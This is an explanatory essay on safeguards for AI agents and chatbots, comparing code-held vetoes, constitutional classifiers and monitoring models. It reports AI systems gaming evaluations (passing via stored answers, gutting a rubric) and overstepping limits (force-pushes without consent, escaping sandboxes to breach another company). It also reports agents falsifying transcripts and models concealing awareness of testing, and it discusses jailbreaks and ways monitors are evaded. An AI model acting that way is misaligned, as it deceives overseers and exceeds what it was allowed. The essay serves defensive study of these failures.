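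In one generous rating, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded errors, and praised this as defensive. Like Gozel's judge, it had detected the fault but counted it as a strength, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric didn't improve the code judge's agreement with the reference ratings. Requiring it to give reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, only 15 of the 54 reference ratings came directly from people. Builders also can't use this fix with a decision model, which gives no reasons.

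PROCTOR has five layers of defence: sealed environments for the agents under test, models given only the information their role requires, mechanical checks on each prompt edit, test cases hidden from the models, and planted cases that a system can pass only by cheating. The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and added examples, reject text that directs the agent to outside tools, and confirm that the edited prompt still works with the surrounding software.

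Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit directed the agent to outside tools | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible test case | 1 |

The six edits that lowered the pass rate had passed both the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests caught all six, more than any other defence caught. The total of 13 probably slightly overstates the system's performance, because it includes the gutted rubric, which, according to the text, only a human audit caught. The two edits with too many examples also resulted from mismatched rules, since the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and the mechanical check allowed one.

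This is a field report, not a controlled experiment. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most of them under 20, and Wahi usually ran each test once. Every model came from the same family, and the system isn't public. The report doesn't compare PROCTOR with the same loop without its gates. It is good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much each layer prevents.

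### What the remedies leave open

Separating the roles prevents a single faulty component from both proposing a bad change and carrying it out. For the email assistant, the people or models that tune it shouldn't also control the judge's threshold. But PROCTOR's Teacher still reads text that another model generated to get its approval. After a rejection, the Optimizer retains the objections and gets up to three attempts, so an edit that passes on the third may be a real improvement or may only be more acceptable to the Teacher. Roles built on the same model may also miss the same errors.

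Frozen test sets show whether an improvement extends beyond the cases used to find it. On Wahi's largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this real evidence of generalisation, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could shift the result by one case. New cases also don't expose an error that the judge makes on every case. Finding that kind of error requires a separate check, such as Gozel's hidden tests or, for personal data, email labels from people who haven't seen the scores.

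Evaluators can detect access to the answers by planting a case that is impossible to pass honestly. Wahi discovered this by accident when agents that had found stored answers passed all 47 cases in a suite, including an impossible one. Without the stored answers, the pass rate was 68.1%. A system that cheats selectively could fail the planted case on purpose, and this method may also miss a system that has only learned to please the judge, because it doesn't need stored answers.

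A system that fails closed blocks whenever a score is missing or unreadable. The filter described in *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks prompts sent to coding agents, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes more than ten seconds, hits a service error or returns anything other than a recognised decision. The stated reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. Failing closed does not protect against a well-formed score that is wrong, and it lets anyone who can cause the judge to fail block harmless work.

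If judges may only add blocks, a corrupted judge can't lift the daily cap, but the personal-data rule still depends on that judge. The rules in code can also have gaps. For instance, Wahi's check for references to outside tools misses any phrasing not on its list.

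## How does the design compare with constitutional classifiers?

The email assistant needs a judge for one of its three rules, while constitutional classifiers cover a subject where nearly every rule needs one. Anthropic developed them to stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they judge the text of a conversation instead of an agent's actions.

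### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the restricted ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers would refuse too many harmless requests.

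A language model then writes questions in every category, with harmless and harmful answers to each. Translating and paraphrasing these examples produces more of them, and another step adds simulated attempts to get past the safeguards. The researchers mixed in harmless conversations from contractors and used the result to train an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the reply as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. If that score exceeds a threshold, code stops the reply midway, because text that the user has already seen can't be taken back.

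A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype of the classifiers. None succeeded in an estimated 3,000 or more hours, but the prototype refused much harmless traffic. A more practical version, reported in January 2025, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. According to Anthropic, someone found one universal jailbreak of this first generation of classifiers in a bug bounty.

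### A probe, a second classifier and a weighted sum

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply alongside its prompt, since some harmful replies look harmless on their own. Human testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per query, but classification took 50% more compute. To reduce this, the researchers added a first check that uses much less compute.

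That check is a linear probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z = W·ψ + b

Here ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for a constant. The total z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 2.2 means about 90% and −2.2 means about 10%.

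The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the model produces anyway. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemma 3 27B. A probe that reads every layer of that model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

Training the probe was harder because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous help. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. The researchers gave more weight to tokens that the probe rated as harmful, so the opening paragraph counted for little. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop a reply.

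When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier. Code then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a 90% probability of harm and the classifier gives 20%. Their logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 the total is about 0.58, or 64%. With a final threshold of 0, code would stop the reply. If the classifier had given 5%, the total would be −0.12 and the reply would continue. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so one near-certain score can outweigh a less certain one. CARE's weighted sum doesn't allow that because its scores are between 0 and 1.

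Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than those of another external classifier were, and the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the same exchanges, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

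| System | Compute, with the older system as 100% | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

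The 3.5% figure means that the new safeguards use 3.5% as much compute as the older ones, not that they add 3.5% to the compute needed to run Claude. If the older safeguards added 23.7%, the new ones add about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe would send about 5,500 to the classifier, and the system would refuse about 50. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built the older design themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

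A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found only one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, but a single finding is weak evidence of an improvement. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average and, if the attempts were independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different Claude models, different rewards and partly different questions. A bounty can also miss jailbreaks. No participant in the bounty for the system in the third row found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

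Anthropic now uses the same two stages against hacking. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier whose verdict is combined with the probe's. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. In Ray's terms this is a substitution, which makes a false block less harmful.

### Formal and substantive authority

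Formally, code makes the decision here too. The probe and the classifier each supply a number but cannot stop a reply themselves. Code applies fixed arithmetic and a threshold to those numbers to determine the outcome, much as in Beno's policy engine.

Formal authority belongs to the component whose output takes effect, while substantive authority belongs to whatever determines that output. One way to locate substantive authority is to check what the code would still block if every model returned its most reassuring score. The email assistant's gate would still block a transfer over the cap and anything after revocation. The code behind a constitutional classifier would block nothing, because it acts only on the scores, so the probe and the classifier hold the substantive authority.

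People keep some of the authority, since they write the constitution and set the threshold. Anthropic describes the threshold as a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. But a wider margin can't correct a classifier that scores dangerous requests as less risky than harmless ones.

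Deciding whether an answer is dangerous requires a judgment about its text. Suppose a user asks Claude why some pesticides are poisonous to people. A textbook answer is high-school chemistry, but an answer with more practical detail might help a poisoner, depending on what a reader could do with it. Code that searched for the names of chemicals would stop the textbook answer and miss dangerous text that never names them. The researchers had no exact test either. To decide whether a jailbreak had worked, they had language models list the details a harmful answer would contain and count how many appeared.

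Hacking raises the same problem, because hired testers and criminals often ask for the same things. Anthropic writes that they differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Code can check part of that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Code can determine exactly whether an account has that access, but access only exempts the account from some blocks and gives code no reason to refuse a particular text.

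Code can enforce many rules about actions because amounts, recipients and permissions are already separate fields in a tool call or its history. Suppose the user revokes the email assistant's access at noon, and at 12:05 it proposes sending the plumber $40 because a pipe has burst. A judge might give the transfer a risk of 0.02 and be right that it is harmless. Code still refuses the transfer because the rule concerns what the user has authorised, which is on record.

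Suppose a laboratory's assistant proposes emailing a 30-page draft to a colleague at an approved address, and some of the procedures in it might help someone make a weapon. Code confirms that access is in force and that the address is on the list. If the only content rule were the personal-data rule, the email would go out without a judge reading it, because that rule covers only unlisted addresses. The builder needs another rule, for dangerous content, that applies to every recipient. If a judge scores the draft at 0.35 against a threshold of 0.5, the gate sends it.

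In this case, code restricts the draft to approved recipients, and the judge decides whether its content may be sent to them. If the judge wrongly approves the draft, it reaches only an approved colleague, though that colleague could still forward it to someone else.

The laboratory could move more of the decision into code by having a safety officer label sensitive files as restricted. Code could then refuse to send those files, or anything that PCAS-style records trace back to them, outside a named group. A person would still have to judge the content, but would do so in advance, and nothing the agent wrote later could change that judgment. A draft the agent wrote from its own general knowledge would have no label, so the judge would still have to decide whether it could be sent.

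### Updating, testing and auditing

To change a constitutional classifier, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples, retrains and tests again. The classifier can then cover a new danger that nobody could define in an exact rule. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). A month later, the company reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many affected harmless work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

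Nobody can predict the effect of such a change from the edited text, because the new examples may also move the classifier's boundary elsewhere. By contrast, anyone can predict the effect of lowering the assistant's daily cap from $500 to $400. Edits to exact rules can also surprise people, as Agenra's file permissions showed, but a proof can sometimes catch mistakes in those rules.

Sometimes a developer can choose a boundary that is much easier to recognise than a user's intent. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source. However, this rule also blocks people with innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

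Checking a classifier takes large samples and people who try to defeat it, whereas checking a spending cap takes only a few tests around the limit and a reading of a short piece of code. Before deploying its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had government institutes in the United States and Britain test several versions. Automated tests stop providing new information sooner than human testers do. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of Anthropic's own test of harmful hacking requests, so that test can't show which requests they still miss.

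Both designs also need tests of the surrounding software. In the 2025 trials, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error. The classifier had flagged the reply, but the code that was supposed to act on its score let up to 128 more tokens through.

As with the plumber's email, an auditor can replay a refusal from the logged numbers but can't learn from them why the classifier's logit was −1.39. The auditor can read in the constitution what the developers intended, but not whether training achieved it. Outsiders have less information, because Sharma, Tong and colleagues withheld some details of the system for security reasons.

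By 2025 Anthropic was also running more powerful classifiers after the fact to look for jailbreaks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) adds a step in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying and gives it a priority for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, this step flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those figures measure agreement between two models, and both may miss the same conversations. Still, since June the step has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

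### What each can promise against an attacker

If the premises of the floor argument hold, the assistant's cap withstands every attacker, including those who use methods nobody has thought of. The evidence for a constitutional classifier is limited to its measured success rate against the people who have tried to break it so far. Blocking a known technique in over 99% of cases doesn't show how well the classifier will block a new one. Even with the known technique, an attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

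Anthropic assumes that some jailbreaks will succeed and plans accordingly. Its draft severity scale grades them from 0 to 4 by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack and how hard they are to discover. No such scale is needed to tell whether a spending cap has failed, though the amount lost would still matter.

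A classifier with a measured error rate can still be very useful when an attacker must get past it many times to cause harm. Sharma, Tong and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Evading the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

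## How does the design compare with oversight by a monitoring model?

In a constitutional classifier, code makes the final decision, though only by comparing the classifier's score with a threshold. When a monitoring model watches an agent, the model itself decides whether to stop an action or raise an alarm, and the surrounding code carries out that decision.

### Stopping an action or raising an alarm

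Some monitoring models, like the email assistant's gate, review each proposed action before it takes effect and can block it. Others read records of what an agent has already done and alert a person when something looks wrong.

If the assistant has already emailed the tenant's news to the plumber, an alarm comes too late for that email, though it may prevent the next one. An alarm can prevent harm only if

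t_detect + t_review + t_stop < t_harm

The terms on the left are the times needed to notice the first suspicious step, review the alarm and stop the agent. The term on the right is the time from that first step until the damage is irreversible. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. That response is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes a day. But an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make 900 calls in 2.5 hours, and it can move money with just one call.

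Raising alarms instead of blocking actions also has advantages. The monitor doesn't hold up the agent, so it can spend longer reading, and it can see how actions turned out. Ten small transfers to ten new recipients may look like theft only when seen together, but a blocking monitor has to decide on the first before the other nine happen. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. The agent also has no refusal to react to if it isn't told about the alarm.

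Google offers both kinds. Its semantic governance policies block tool calls, while its Agent Anomaly Detection looks for suspicious behaviour and reports it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*).

### The order of checks in auto mode

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 and has published an unusually full account of it. A tool call passes through these checks in order:

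1. Code applies the deny rules, which block the call, and the ask rules, which always bring up a prompt.
2. Code lets through calls that match a narrow allow rule, tools on a fixed list that can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder. Users can review those edits later through version control.
3. A classifier judges everything else.
4. Code counts the classifier's refusals. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it hands over to a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process.

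The count is the input that Ray's formal gate lacks, and the agent can't argue with it. After an ordinary refusal, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Code denies the call if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, follows a prompt with more than 20 default rules about what to block. They cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logging and skipping review on shared systems. Users can add their own rules in plain English. Some rules are "soft" denials, which an exception or a specific request from the user can lift, and others are "hard" denials, which nothing is supposed to lift.

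A hard denial still differs from a deny rule in the permission settings, because the classifier has to read the denial and recognise that it applies, whereas code matches the deny rule against the tool call. If the email assistant ran under the same system, "never email an unlisted address" would be a veto if it were written as a deny rule and code could check the address, but a firm instruction to a model if it were written as a hard denial.

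### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it might convince the classifier that the user had already approved an action. It removes tool results because they are where planted instructions usually arrive. For example, if a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website, and the agent proposes to do so, the classifier never reads the file but can still detect that the user didn't ask for this.

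Anthropic also tested versions of the classifier that saw different inputs. Including the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching agents that went too far. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions users had plainly requested.

In the chosen version, if the agent proposes to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A record of where data came from, like the one PCAS keeps, would settle that. By August, Anthropic had begun to give the classifier some facts that don't depend on the agent's account of them. For example, the classifier now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

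Because the agent still reads tool results, a separate probe scans them first. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning but doesn't remove the text. To succeed, an attack therefore has to mislead the agent despite any warning and get it to make a tool call that the classifier accepts.

Delegation between agents creates another problem. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the second agent, so everything the first agent requests seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the second agent receives it, when the request can still be traced to the first agent. When the results come back, the classifier also checks the second agent's actions, because planted text may have misled that agent while it worked. If this second check finds signs of a problem, the classifier only issues a warning.

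### Fewer interruptions, more misses

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before answering. Claude Code blocks the call only if both stages flag it.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
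| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real traffic, the second stage cut about 850 false blocks to about 40. It also released some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If m₁ is the first stage's miss rate and m₂ is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases, then

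overall miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With an overall rate of 17% and m₁ at 6.6%, m₂ is about 11%. On the synthetic attempts, m₂ is about 4%. So the second stage released roughly 95% of the harmless calls that reached it and about 11% of the overeager ones.

Builders might well accept that trade-off. With the first stage alone, 200 harmless calls would cause about 17 false blocks, close to the 20 that end the session's autonomy. With both stages, they would cause fewer than one, and a false block usually takes only one retry to resolve. But with a 17% miss rate, auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, as Anthropic says.

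That figure is uncertain, since nine misses in 52 cases gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

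The limit of three refusals in a row offers only modest protection at this miss rate. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same action probably aren't independent, so the real figure is likely lower.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After the changes, Apollo retested the classifier on both the shared attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These attacks are more malicious than an agent's ordinary overreach, so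 the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17% figure.

### Seeing the danger but misreading the consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier classifies this as destructive but treats the user's request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

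Code can recognise the usual forms of a force-push, but it can't tell whether "clean up the PR" authorises one. Searching the user's messages for "force-push" wouldn't settle this, because the words also occur in messages like "yesterday's force-push broke everything". A rule against every force-push would be exact and would catch this miss. A team that never needs the command should write such a rule, but other teams would lose a legitimate tool.

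A builder can instead have the gate show the user the exact command and, if the user consents, issue a permit for that command only, as Agenra does for emails. Code can then check the permit without interpreting anything, but this brings back the approval prompts that Anthropic designed auto mode to remove.

Anthropic has tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, and reports that every fix so far has done more harm than good. It already instructs the classifier that a general request doesn't authorise a specific destructive act. This rule is hard to apply because people usually ask for outcomes and leave the steps to the agent. A classifier that allowed only the steps a user had named would block much of what users want.

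### Google's judge

Under Google's semantic governance policies, a model judges every kind of tool call before it runs, including the safe kinds that auto mode exempts from model review. A call has to fit both the company's written rules and the user's request. The check against the request is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules.

Pogorelec describes Google's example of a finance team's agent whose single rule is that unreleased results may go only to company addresses until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the controller and refuses one to an outside investor. Later the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The rule doesn't mention deletion, but the judge refuses the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

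As with the personal-data rule, checking addresses against a permitted list doesn't show which emails contain unreleased results. The deletion is an even stronger reason to use a model, because a model can catch it without anyone having foreseen it.

The Google engineer who warns that verdicts may vary advises companies to begin in dry run mode, in which the judge records its verdicts but blocks nothing, and to keep their other controls. The engineer also advises them to put facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of the announcement, in the agent's instructions, because the judge can't look them up. A dry run will show which harmless calls the judge would block, but it will show how much the verdicts vary only if someone sends the same calls several times.

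The judge writes a reason for each verdict. In a sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the judge allowed a refund partly because the order number had the required length. It used 1,859 tokens to reach that verdict, nearly all of them to read the request and its context. Code could have checked the order number's length with almost no computation.

A gateway set up according to Google's instructions fails closed, meaning it blocks a call if it can't reach the judge. This doesn't help with calls that are never sent to the judge. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece, or calls to a model service whose address is missing from the gateway's configuration. An administrator who reads only the log of verdicts won't see either gap.

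### Monitors inside the laboratories

AI companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use, and this monitoring mostly raises alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of layers, starting with probes that read a model's internal activity, much like the first stage of the newer constitutional classifiers. The later layers are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The stated aim is to let people step in before an incident gets worse.

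OpenAI doesn't rely on these monitors alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists sandboxes and safeguards that block as separate layers. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents monitoring as one of three ways to learn how a model behaves, alongside fixed tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and says each has limits.

An incident in July shows why it matters whether a monitor is running. Agents working on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI reconstructed this after the fact, but if it is right, the alarm would easily have met the time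 condition.

Anderson's requirements that a check always run and be tamper-proof also apply to monitors. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined how much of OpenAI's agent activity its monitoring system covered in July and whether agents could disable or subvert the system. They found new vulnerabilities.

Agents may also tamper with the transcripts that a monitor reads. According to Henry, outside investigators of the July breach found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The changes were small, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better falsifications. A gate avoids this weakness if it writes its own record of each action where the agent can't change it.

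Even an unaltered transcript may omit reasoning that a monitor needs to see. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now works on monitoring because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text will therefore have less evidence, so Lindsey says it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

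One way to read that activity is to translate it into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from only that description. A closer match means the description carried more information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

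Training rewards descriptions that allow the numbers to be rebuilt accurately, though, and doesn't directly reward them for being true. A description could contain the information needed to rebuild the numbers and still mislead a person who reads it.

Monitoring a model's reasoning and blocking its actions can make up for each other's weaknesses. Anthropic points out that auto mode can stop a model that hides its intentions if the action itself breaks a rule. A monitor that reads reasoning can detect a harmful plan even when every action so far looks harmless.

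### Sandboxes or classifiers

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, whatever the agent intends. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day auto mode launched, Willison (2026) argued that coding agents should run in a sandbox by default. Willison distrusts AI-based defences against prompt injection because their verdicts aren't deterministic, and would much rather trust fixed limits on files and connections.

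Willison also gives an example of an attack the classifier could miss. Its default rules allowed an agent to install the software packages a project already lists. If the list doesn't fix the versions, the agent may install a new release that an attacker has tampered with. This had happened that same morning to users of the LiteLLM package. The install command looks routine, and the danger is in a file the classifier never reads. A sandbox wouldn't detect the bad package either, but it could stop the package from sending stolen passwords to an unknown address.

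Anthropic says that sandboxes take constant upkeep and that people don't use the alternatives well. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Asking a person each time is simple, but Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of prompts, and 97% by August. These rates don't prove carelessness by themselves, because nearly all the requests may have been fine.

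For a later, more informative experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| The person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
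| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. People refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the same people had also reviewed the commands auto mode allowed, they would have caught six more, raising the total to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so developers responsible for a live system may do better. Both columns also concern clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode's known weakness is ambiguous consent. Even so, a gap this large makes it hard to treat an ordinary approval prompt as a strong safeguard. The gap also matters for gates in which code sends doubtful cases to a person. Users refused 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual commands, so such a gate may get more careful answers if it asks rarely and about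 larger decisions.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

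Anthropic's best result on prompt injection, the subject of Willison's objection, provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, recorded no successes in 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models with no added safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the resistance.

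Willison's conclusion seems right for limits that can be fixed in advance, mainly because a sandbox's boundary doesn't depend on interpreting anything correctly. Variation between a classifier's verdicts matters less, since a classifier that always gave the same verdict could still misread the same request for consent every time. A sandbox does still depend on the software that enforces it, as the escapes in July showed.

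A sandbox can't stop the force-push if the repository is inside its boundary. The agent needs to reach the repository to do its work, and the harmful command goes to the same address as the useful ones. Someone or something has to judge the command, but in practice there is often no check at all, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. A builder who can maintain a sandbox should run the classifier inside one, so that if the classifier misreads a request, the damage is limited to what the agent can reach.

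### The three designs side by side

Learned safeguards also need testing for as long as they are in use, and the quality of the tests depends on the testers' skill. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* acknowledges that future attackers may be more sophisticated than its red-teamers and bounty hunters can imitate. In October 2026 the company reported that it had met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined.

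| | Veto held by code | Constitutional classifier | Monitoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is judged | The fields of a proposed action and its recorded history; a judge's score where a rule turns on meaning | The text of a conversation as the chatbot writes it | Proposed actions, or transcripts and internal activity after the fact |
| Who can refuse | Code, whatever score a model returns | Code in form, the classifier in substance | The model, if it blocks; a person, if it only raises an alarm |
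| What can be proved | Checkable rules hold if every action passes the gate, nobody can alter it and the code is correct | That code applied the threshold, but not that the score was right | That fixed rules and counters around the model hold, but not that its verdict was right |
| Typical failure | A gap in the rules, a route around the gate, or a judge's miss on a judged rule | A new jailbreak, or a refused harmless question | Misread consent, activity that nobody monitors, or an alarm that comes too late |
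| Cost | Under a millisecond to evaluate written rules, plus upkeep and lost useful work; a model call for judged rules | About 1% more computing in the newest version, plus retraining and attack tests | A model call for each action it checks, plus reviewers' time for alarms |
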